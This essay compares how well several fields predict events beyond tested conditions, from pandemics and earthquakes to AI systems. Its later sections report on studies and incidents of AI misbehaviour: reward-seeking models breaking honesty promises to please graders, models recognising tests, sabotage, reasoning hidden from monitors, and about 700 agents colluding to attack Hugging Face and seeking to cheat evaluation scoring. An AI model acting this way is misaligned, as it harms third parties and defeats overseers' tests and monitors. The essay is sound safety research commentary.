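American health agencies are trying to have models ready before the next pandemic. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025) describes a CDC forecasting centre and a national network that connects modellers with health departments. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (2025) describes shared software for collecting, combining and scoring forecasts, which might have let the COVID-19 hub start earlier had it been available. In a survey the paper cites, 45 of 50 states and territories said predictive modelling would help them in the next emergency.

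These tools work only once there are cases to count. H5N1 avian influenza has spread widely in birds and infected American dairy herds, but nobody has observed it spreading steadily from person to person, so modellers have to assume a reproduction number.

In 2005 two groups modelled an imagined outbreak in rural South-East Asia. One found that targeted antiviral drugs would probably contain the virus if its R₀ was below 1.6, and that vaccinating people in advance could raise this limit to 2.1. Whether the plan works therefore depends on R₀, which nobody can measure until the outbreak begins. The final-size equation predicts that, without any response, 64% of people would be infected at an R₀ of 1.6 and 82% at 2.1.

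A fast response matters at any of these values. In a random version of the basic model, the chain of infections from a single case dies out without intervention with probability 1/R₀. When R₀ is 1.6, that probability is about 62% for one case, but the chance that the chains from ten infectious people all die out is below 1%. Philip Cherian and Gautam Menon of Ashoka University reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a detailed simulation of an Indian village. Quarantining the households of contacts after two detected cases almost always stopped the outbreak, but by ten cases the virus had very probably escaped containment.

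The absence of spread so far is weak evidence about the future R₀. Suppose investigators followed 70 people who had caught the virus from animals and found that none had infected anyone else. By the 3/n rule, the average number of onward infections per case would be below about 0.04. But that bound applies to the virus as it is now, and planners worry about one that has mutated to spread between people.

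Modellers may even assume the wrong general type of disease. To match infection rates in past flu pandemics, the Imperial team assumed in its influenza model that schoolchildren have twice as many contacts per person at school as elsewhere. COVID-19 killed mainly old people, and Rice and colleagues concluded that the measures that save the most lives differ from those for influenza. A plan that modellers have tested against only one assumed virus could likewise fail if H5N1 begins to spread with an unexpected age pattern.

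## What the fields share, where they differ, and how often their error bars fail

A pandemic plan built for influenza and a hazard map that leaves out the largest earthquake can both fail because their models don't include the event that occurs. The seven fields differ less in how they fail than in what they base their predictions on and how soon anyone learns of a mistake.

| Field | Barrier to testing | What anchors the extrapolation | How often predictions meet results | Best-known surprise | Independent checks |
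| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear warheads | Policy | Old nuclear tests, physics codes | Often for parts, never since 1992 for a whole warhead | Castle Bravo test, 1954 | The other design laboratory, JASON |
| Fusion ignition | No laser had reached the conditions | Physics codes, nearby shots | After every shot | No ignition by 2012 | Outside review panels |
| Climate | One Earth, slow response | Conservation of energy, past climates | Yearly, though trends take decades | Energy imbalance growing about twice as fast as in models | Rival modelling groups, the IPCC |
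| Floods and storms | Rarity | Statistics of extremes, old flood marks | Yearly for ordinary floods, hardly ever at the design level | Ahr flood, 2021 | Academic researchers, often after a disaster |
| Earthquakes | Rarity, size of structures | Earthquake statistics, shake tables | Often for moderate earthquakes, rarely for great ones | Tohoku, 2011 | Review panels, registered forecasts |
| Nuclear waste | Slowness | Chemistry, decay rates, natural analogues | Never for a whole repository | Burst drum in New Mexico, 2014 | National regulators |
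| Pandemics | The test would be the harm | Past outbreaks, early case counts | Weekly during an epidemic, never before one | New variants, 2021 | Forecast hubs |

### Where confidence is justified

Confidence is highest where getting from the data to the prediction relies mostly on well-tested laws. Old climate projections did well on global average temperature largely because energy is conserved at any level of carbon dioxide. It also helps to check predictions against results often, and the 2022 fusion ignition forecast drew on a decade of similar shots. Where neither is available, a safety margin can make up for a bad prediction. The Onagawa nuclear plant, for example, survived the 2011 tsunami because it was built high enough above the sea.

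The failed ignition campaign fits this pattern badly, because its simulations greatly overpredicted performance even though its scientists used well-tested physics and got a result after every shot. A capsule amplifies small flaws, whereas many local errors in a climate model average out over the globe. Known laws therefore help most when small errors do not grow into large errors in the prediction.

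Pandemic forecasters have their predictions scored more often than almost anyone else in the table, but about a third of the models in the US hub did no better than a naive rule. Frequent scoring gave users a reliable measure of how bad these forecasts were, even though it didn't make them good. That record is still a reason to trust the ensemble's error bars more than those of a model with no record.

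Warhead designers express a good deal of confidence without testing complete weapons, and they rely heavily on margins. But they calculate those margins partly with the codes whose accuracy is in dispute. A margin is more useful when its size doesn't depend on the prediction whose errors it is meant to cover, as at Onagawa, where anyone could measure the height of the site without a model of earthquakes.

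### Omitted mechanisms and wrong numbers

Most of the surprises in the table came from something the model left out. The gauge record on the Ahr contained almost nothing about the great summer floods, and Japan's official assessment did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the same kind of mistake in the Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected lithium-7's contribution to the explosion. In an older example, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also produces heat.

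Some cases don't fit, because the error was in a quantity that had been included. Bangkok's towers swayed too much because the Thai standard had the wrong value for damping. The Imperial College model of COVID-19 followed British deaths only after other researchers raised its reproduction number. In physics, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) report in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* that Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air.

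The distinction between a missing mechanism and a bad parameter also depends on how people describe a model. We could say that Japan's assessors omitted a mechanism by ignoring ruptures across several segments of the trench, or describe the same error as setting the maximum magnitude parameter too low. At the National Ignition Facility, modellers included the tent that held the capsule but underestimated its effect. The comparison is also biased, because parameter errors that stay within the published range don't become famous.

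A weaker claim still holds despite these objections, namely that the largest errors tend to come from factors the analysts did not vary. Running the Ahr calculation thousands of times with slightly different gauge readings would not have predicted a flood like the one in 2021. To find such errors, analysts need a different model, older evidence or a critic with different assumptions.

### How often published ranges miss

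If analysts often leave out important effects, their stated uncertainties should be too small. Researchers have checked this in fields where the right answer later became known. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old values of physical constants with later ones. They measured the share of new values that lie more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation from the old value, as *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) explains. If the error bars are correct and the errors are normally distributed, this share should be about 2%.

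The cut-off of 2.3 matters because many error bars in physics cover only one standard deviation. Even perfect ones should miss the true value about a third of the time, as *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) points out about historical graphs of particle data. The errors in old measurements of the speed of light were too large to explain this way. In the 1930s and 1940s the results dipped so far that some physicists proposed that the speed itself was changing.

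Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, used a much larger sample of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements by their combined uncertainty, so he didn't have to assume that the later one was right. López-Corredoira (2022), in *Hubble tensions*, examined 163 published values of the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, and measured how far each lay from their weighted average.

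In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% ranges for four outcomes of the epidemic in 2020.

| Comparison | Source | Should fall outside | Did fall outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later values of physical constants, 2.3 standard deviations | Henrion and Fischhoff | 2% | 10–40% |
| Pairs of measurements of seven constants, 2 combined uncertainties | Bailey | 4.6% | 22% |
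| The same pairs, 5 combined uncertainties | Bailey | 0.00006% | 7.8% |
| Hubble constant, 3 standard errors | López-Corredoira | 0.27% | 11.7% |
| 98% ranges from experts and lay people, typical results | Hammitt and Shlyakhter | 2% | 20–45% |
| COVID-19 experts' 75% ranges | *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* | 25% | about 55% |

Moderate errors are several times more common than the stated uncertainties imply, and extreme errors exceed the expected rate by a much larger factor. If errors followed the normal curve, two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty less than once in a million comparisons. For the seven constants, this happened about once in 13, partly because Newton's gravitational constant is hard to measure. A model's central estimate and ordinary error bar may therefore be usable even when its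 estimate of a one-in-a-million event is badly wrong.

Close agreement between measurements can also be a sign of bias. Henrion and Fischhoff found that the measured values of one quantity, the ratio of two standards for electrical resistance, were too close together. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* puts the odds of such close clustering at 1 in 200 and notes that the experimenters knew the ratio should equal one. Bailey's data are consistent with this kind of bias, since large disagreements were most frequent in comparisons where no laboratory knew what result to expect.

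Error bars seem to fail more often for social forecasts than for physical measurements. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, compared United Nations population projections and American energy forecasts with what happened. In the curves that he and Hammitt later used to summarise these records, physical measurements miss by more than two stated standard deviations about 25% of the time, and the population and energy projections almost 50% of the time, compared with an expected 5%. The forecasters hadn't said how likely their "low" to "high" ranges were to contain the outcome, so Shlyakhter had to assume 68%. Energy forecasts made closer to the target year had smaller errors but also narrower ranges, so misses that were large relative to the ranges remained about as common. This pattern doesn't depend much on the 68% assumption.

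Shlyakhter's remedy is to widen new ranges by a factor based on past errors. Bailey's figures indicate that this factor can be nearly four. To cover 95% of the differences between measurements of the constants, a range has to extend to 7.2 combined uncertainties instead of the usual 1.96. For medical research, it has to extend to 3.5.

López-Corredoira applied the same idea to the current dispute over the Hubble constant, which two methods measure as 74.0 ± 1.4 and 67.4 ± 0.5 kilometres per second per megaparsec. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 90,000 cases if errors followed a normal curve, but once in 28 based on the historical record of misses. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) attributes such discrepancies to underestimated errors instead of new physics. The record makes that explanation plausible but can't establish that either measurement is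 wrong. Measurements since 2001 have agreed better than older ones, so the record may overstate how often error bars fail now.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters as an exception to overconfidence, because their probabilities for rain match how often it rains. Forecasters make many similar predictions and quickly learn the results. People predicting behaviour in an untested regime have neither advantage, so the poor records above are a better guide to the reliability of their error bars than the forecasters' record is.

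### Weighting experts by test questions

When data are lacking, analysts often ask experts for probabilities, as they do for the branches of an earthquake logic tree. Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts whose stated uncertainties have proved realistic. The experts answer the questions of interest and roughly ten test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

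Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains the scoring. For every question, each expert gives five values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into six intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the shares of true answers in the six intervals should be close to 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5%. With N questions, the mismatch is

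2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the actual share in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and the product determines the expert's weight.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. For the first, the true answers fall 0, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0 times in the six intervals, for an accuracy score of 0.82. The second is overconfident, with counts of 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 and a score of 0.01. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles the information score, but even if the second expert's ranges are half as wide, the first gets about 40 times as much weight. Cooke designed the method this way so that experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

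The method seems to improve predictions. In a preprint, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used the simple average of experts' median estimates as a baseline. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on the baseline by 29%, and weighting the experts by performance improved on it by 43%. Much of the gain therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty, even without testing them.

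Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only large differences in accuracy. A more serious limit for untested regimes is that the test questions need known answers. An expert who judges today's ice sheets well may still be wrong about ice sheets in a much warmer climate. Bailey found that good calibration on one kind of problem didn't carry over to another, even within the same six experienced national laboratories. Their comparisons of physical standards such as mass and length had few extreme disagreements, but their chemical analyses had many.

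### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some risk assessments give probabilities so small that nobody could compare them with a record. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is conditional on the argument behind it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported one. This correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, such as a reported risk of 10%.

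The estimate cannot be lower than the second term, however small the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In a talk, a physicist who had worked on its safety put the probability that it would create a dangerous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. An error somewhere in the reasoning is far more likely than that, so the number is of little use as an estimate of the risk.

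To find out how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of these papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They regard this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers stay in print. The figure is a rough guide to the rate of flaws in safety reports, which cover other subjects and may get more checking. Long arguments also have more chances for error. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

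Critics can object that an unnoticed error might just as well make the true risk lower, but Ord and colleagues answer that when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any alternative is higher. Critics can also object that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar worry, that a large enough claimed disaster could justify any precaution. It answers partly by considering who is raising the concern, and adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

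The weakest point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what this number is for the collider. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the floor in the example would drop to one in a trillion and the report's figure would stand. The number is hard to estimate because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Five years after the earlier collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction to a real gap in its safety argument, and the corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

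For some risks, people can estimate how likely an event would be if their model were wrong. The gauge record on the Ahr implied that a flood like that of 2021 should occur less than once in 100 million years. Suppose planners had allowed a 1% chance that the fitted curve was badly wrong, and had based the risk in that case on the flood of 1804, which suggests a yearly chance of roughly one in 200. Their combined estimate would have been about one in 20,000 a year, some 5,000 times higher than the curve implied.

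A second argument can lower the floor, but only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose another argument reaches the same conclusion and also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail in one case in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that both rest on the same false premise, the total is about one in 10 million. Most of that risk comes from the shared premise, and further arguments that rely on it won't reduce that part.

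## What can now be predicted about AI systems beyond tested conditions

Many safety arguments for AI systems assume that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it has real power. Nobody can check this directly, because in the critical AI regime a system that acted against its developers' intentions could cause irreversible harm, and a realistic test would carry the same risk.

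Testers can offer an AI system pretend power to see how it might use real power. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. His good conduct reveals little, because the townspeople can still throw him out. An AI system that falls for a fake opportunity is also less capable than one that would see through it. Researchers could try to recreate the internal state a system would have with real power, but they would need a theory of how its mind works, and nobody could have tested that theory on a system that had such power.

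The argument establishes that the laboratory differs from the real case, but not how much the difference matters. Climate scientists also make predictions about conditions they cannot test, and they do well where the same physical law holds in both tested and untested conditions. AI researchers have found some regularities too, mostly in how capable a model will be.

### Forecasting capabilities

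A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%.

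Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the earlier work had recommended too little training data for large models, partly because it had not adjusted one training setting to the length of each run. The general form of the law still held.

The best-known forecast came with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes fitting the curve

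L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models, where C is computation, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of computation removes. The smaller models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, and it closely matched the final loss on a body of code that the model had not trained on.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. On a separate reasoning task, performance had fallen with size across several smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

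More recent forecasts of general capability mostly extend trends in test scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so forecasters can extend a single trend instead of one for each benchmark. But that trend only describes past progress, and it may change when developers train their models differently.

Researchers can also extrapolate within a single training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader, usually automated, scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single direction of change in a model's parameters accounts for most of the resulting gain in reasoning. This direction develops almost linearly, so researchers can use its early course to predict the results of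 further training. That could save developers computation, but it predicts only the model's score on the kind of task it is training on.

### Why loss is easier to predict than behaviour

Loss is an average over a very large number of small predictions, so irregularities in individual cases largely cancel, much as local errors do in a global temperature. But behaviour often depends on thresholds. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

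When a task has several steps and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right, steady improvement in the steps can look like a sudden new ability. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from this all-or-nothing scoring. If this is right, forecasters can predict better by measuring performance on each step, but only for tasks whose steps are known in advance.

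Average loss is also nearly useless for predicting rare behaviour. If one answer in a million contains dangerous instructions, adding or removing that answer changes the average by too little to notice. Later training can make two models with the same loss behave quite differently. A developer who wants to know how often a model will do something harmful has to measure that behaviour directly, but it may never appear in a test of ordinary size.

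### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from a test with no failures. Developers typically test hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may process billions a day. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 answers without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, so 100,000 queries could still produce about 300 failures.

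A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. They can estimate p by sampling many answers, or calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Two queries that both look safe in a single trial may have values of p that differ by a factor of a million.

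The forecast uses the riskiest queries in the sample:

1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of queries, 1/n, that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to a larger n and convert back to a probability.

The predicted score of the riskiest of n queries is ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and its elicitation probability is exp(−e^(−ψₙ)). The straight line comes from the extreme value theory that hydrologists use for floods, in the case where the tail is exponential.

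Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here two-thirds, where p is the riskiest query's chance of producing a harmful answer. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of 1.7%. Adding up the risk from all 100,000 queries gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer, even though no single query is very dangerous. The original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

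### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They also tested whether different developer instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They generated up to 100,000 queries per case, made forecasts from as few as 100 of them, and checked the forecasts against the rest. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

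The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of the worst query, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
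| Risk of the worst developer instructions, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of developer instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by a great deal. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was less than 0.02. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

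Most of the misuse results concern one exact harmful sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to the multiple-choice questions may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

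The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they have not tested this, and they fit the line to only ten points. Dutch engineers took a similar risk when they used 65 years of sea-level records to estimate a 10,000-year flood.

The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Suppose one real query in ten million creates a kind of situation missing from the test sample, and half of those queries lead to a harmful act. A billion queries would then include about 100 such situations and 50 harmful acts. The fitted line would not predict them because the sample, like the gauge record on the Ahr, lacks events of the relevant kind.

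Malicious users change their queries in response to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would help with gradual changes but much less in the critical AI regime, where the first failure might be irreversible. The method is best suited to predicting how often a known kind of failure will occur when a model handles many more requests of the same kinds.

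### Measuring what a model is trying to achieve

To predict behaviour when the inputs change, developers need to know why a model behaves well now. A model might do what its developers intend or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is a reward-seeker by changing what it believes. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their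 behaviour. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that each copy's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
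| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This is good evidence that the later versions became more sensitive to the grader, not just more willing to believe the documents in general.

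As a check, the team also examined versions of an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues predict that reward-seeking will increase in future models as companies do more reinforcement learning. So far the evidence comes mainly from one training run, without the safety training that released models receive. The first outside check in December, vigji's blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker* (2026), failed to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce it. Even so, the result counts against a simple rule that any reinforcement learning makes a model a reward-seeker.

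A perfect measurement of reward-seeking could show that a system's clean test record is unreliable evidence, but we still couldn't predict from it how the system would behave in untested conditions. A reward-seeker behaves well because it expects a grader's approval, so its record reveals little about what it would do when no grader is present or when it could take control of the grader.

### Predicting which traits training will spread

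Some researchers want to predict such changes before training instead of measuring them afterwards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training reinforces the answer, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose 20% of answers have a confident tone and training reinforces them 1.2 times as strongly as the others. The covariance is 0.032 and the average is 1.04, so after one round about 23% of answers are confident. The tone spreads even if the grader never looks at it, as long as confident answers also tend to be better in some way that the grader rewards.

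In a small artificial model, the Price equation tracked the spread of traits very well. This is limited evidence that it can forecast, because the equation is an accounting identity. It gives the right change once the covariance is known, but a forecaster needs to know the covariance in advance.

In the artificial model, a trait that no answer displays can't spread or shrink, however strongly it would affect the reward. This matters for the critical AI regime because if an AI system never gets a real chance to seize power during training, selection can't act directly on what it would do with one. If it later got that chance, its behaviour would depend on how it generalises from other situations.

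Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report confirming it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

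*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose every successful update raises a strategy's weight by 1%, and a training run has 1,000 updates. Reward-seeking works in every environment but starts out 1,000 times rarer than each habit that works in only one. With a single environment, both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so reward-seeking stays 1,000 times rarer. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each habit grows only 2.7-fold while reward-seeking still grows 21,000-fold, so it ends up about eight times as common as any one habit.

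The prediction is valuable because it could fail. Developers can test it by training two copies of a model with equal computation, one on varied tasks and one on similar tasks, and using the method applied to o3 to compare them. The prediction is also uncomfortable because varied training is a common way to make models more capable and reliable.

### When models recognise tests

Unlike bridges, some AI models might behave differently when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A simple human baseline scored 0.92.

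Recognising a test doesn't by itself change a model's behaviour, but Højmark and colleagues give examples of newer models that recognised tests of reward-seeking and acted on it. One model identified a grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5 treated a contrast between graders' and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users supposedly preferred. The team picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens. The team used training to change the models' beliefs about what graders prefer, instead of stating the preference in the prompt, partly because models can recognise such tests and partly because they would probably disbelieve such false and often implausible claims if they read them in a prompt.

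A model that recognises tests could misbehave far more often in real use than its test record suggests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Testers would then expect to see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of trials, and would have a 22% chance of seeing none in 300 trials. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the misbehaviour.

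UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says its sabotage tests are limited by models recognising that they are being tested and by the small number of scenarios. Its results also give reason to be cautious about extrapolating from one model to the next. Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't seem to behave the same way. Testers can make ordinary tasks more realistic by copying them from real use, but they can't do this for the critical AI regime because there is no record of a system with such power.

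### Reasoning that reveals less

If a test record is unreliable, developers can look at how a model reached its decision. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and developers often use a second AI system to check both the reasoning and the actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make these checks possible are weakening.

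Reading a model's written reasoning is a better check for harmful plans if the model has to write down its working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other work. But a model that can do more reasoning unseen could also plan something harmful unseen, so written reasoning that shows no harmful plan is weaker evidence of safety than it was a year ago.

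In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to describe how oversight of AI was likely to erode without effective intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) then compared that forecast with tests of new models. Many of the properties it tracked were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. This is one of the few forecasts about AI oversight that anyone has followed up, but it gave only a direction of change, not a number, and the same institute made and judged it.

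### Behaviour that appears only among many agents

Most evaluations test one model at a time, but companies increasingly run many copies at once as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

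The agents divided up work and assigned one another tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They are less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, because the agents did not achieve their main goal of finding a general way to cheat the evaluation's scoring during the period under review.

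Testing agents in isolation could easily have missed this. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting forbidden cooperation. Tests on single agents would suggest that about one of 1,200 will try it. But the chance that at least one does is 70%, and the outcome then depends on how many others join in. Of the 533 agents that had been active in the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined, even though agents recognised that the activity was out of scope and unethical. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they know how often a virus jumps from animals to people but not how well it spreads between people.

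The incident also violates the assumption, behind the forecasts of rare failures, that each agent's situation is a random draw from the conditions in the test. Once agents communicate, each one's inputs include messages from the others, so the assumption no longer holds. Developers can test many agents together, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and some behaviour may appear only in groups larger than those they test.

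On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described what had surprised her about the incident and called it a major warning shot. She had spent days examining the evidence, and the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigation's agreed scope did not include whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

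## What a predictive science of AI in the critical regime would require

METR's investigators could reconstruct what the agents in the Hugging Face attack had done, but nobody can calculate from that record what the same agents would do with more power. Judging by the older fields, a credible calculation would need a list of failure modes, a theory, safe experiments, scored forecasts, outside assessors, margins and a rule for stopping. AI developers have built parts of most of these, many of them in 2026, but the theory is furthest behind.

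### Failure modes with measurable thresholds

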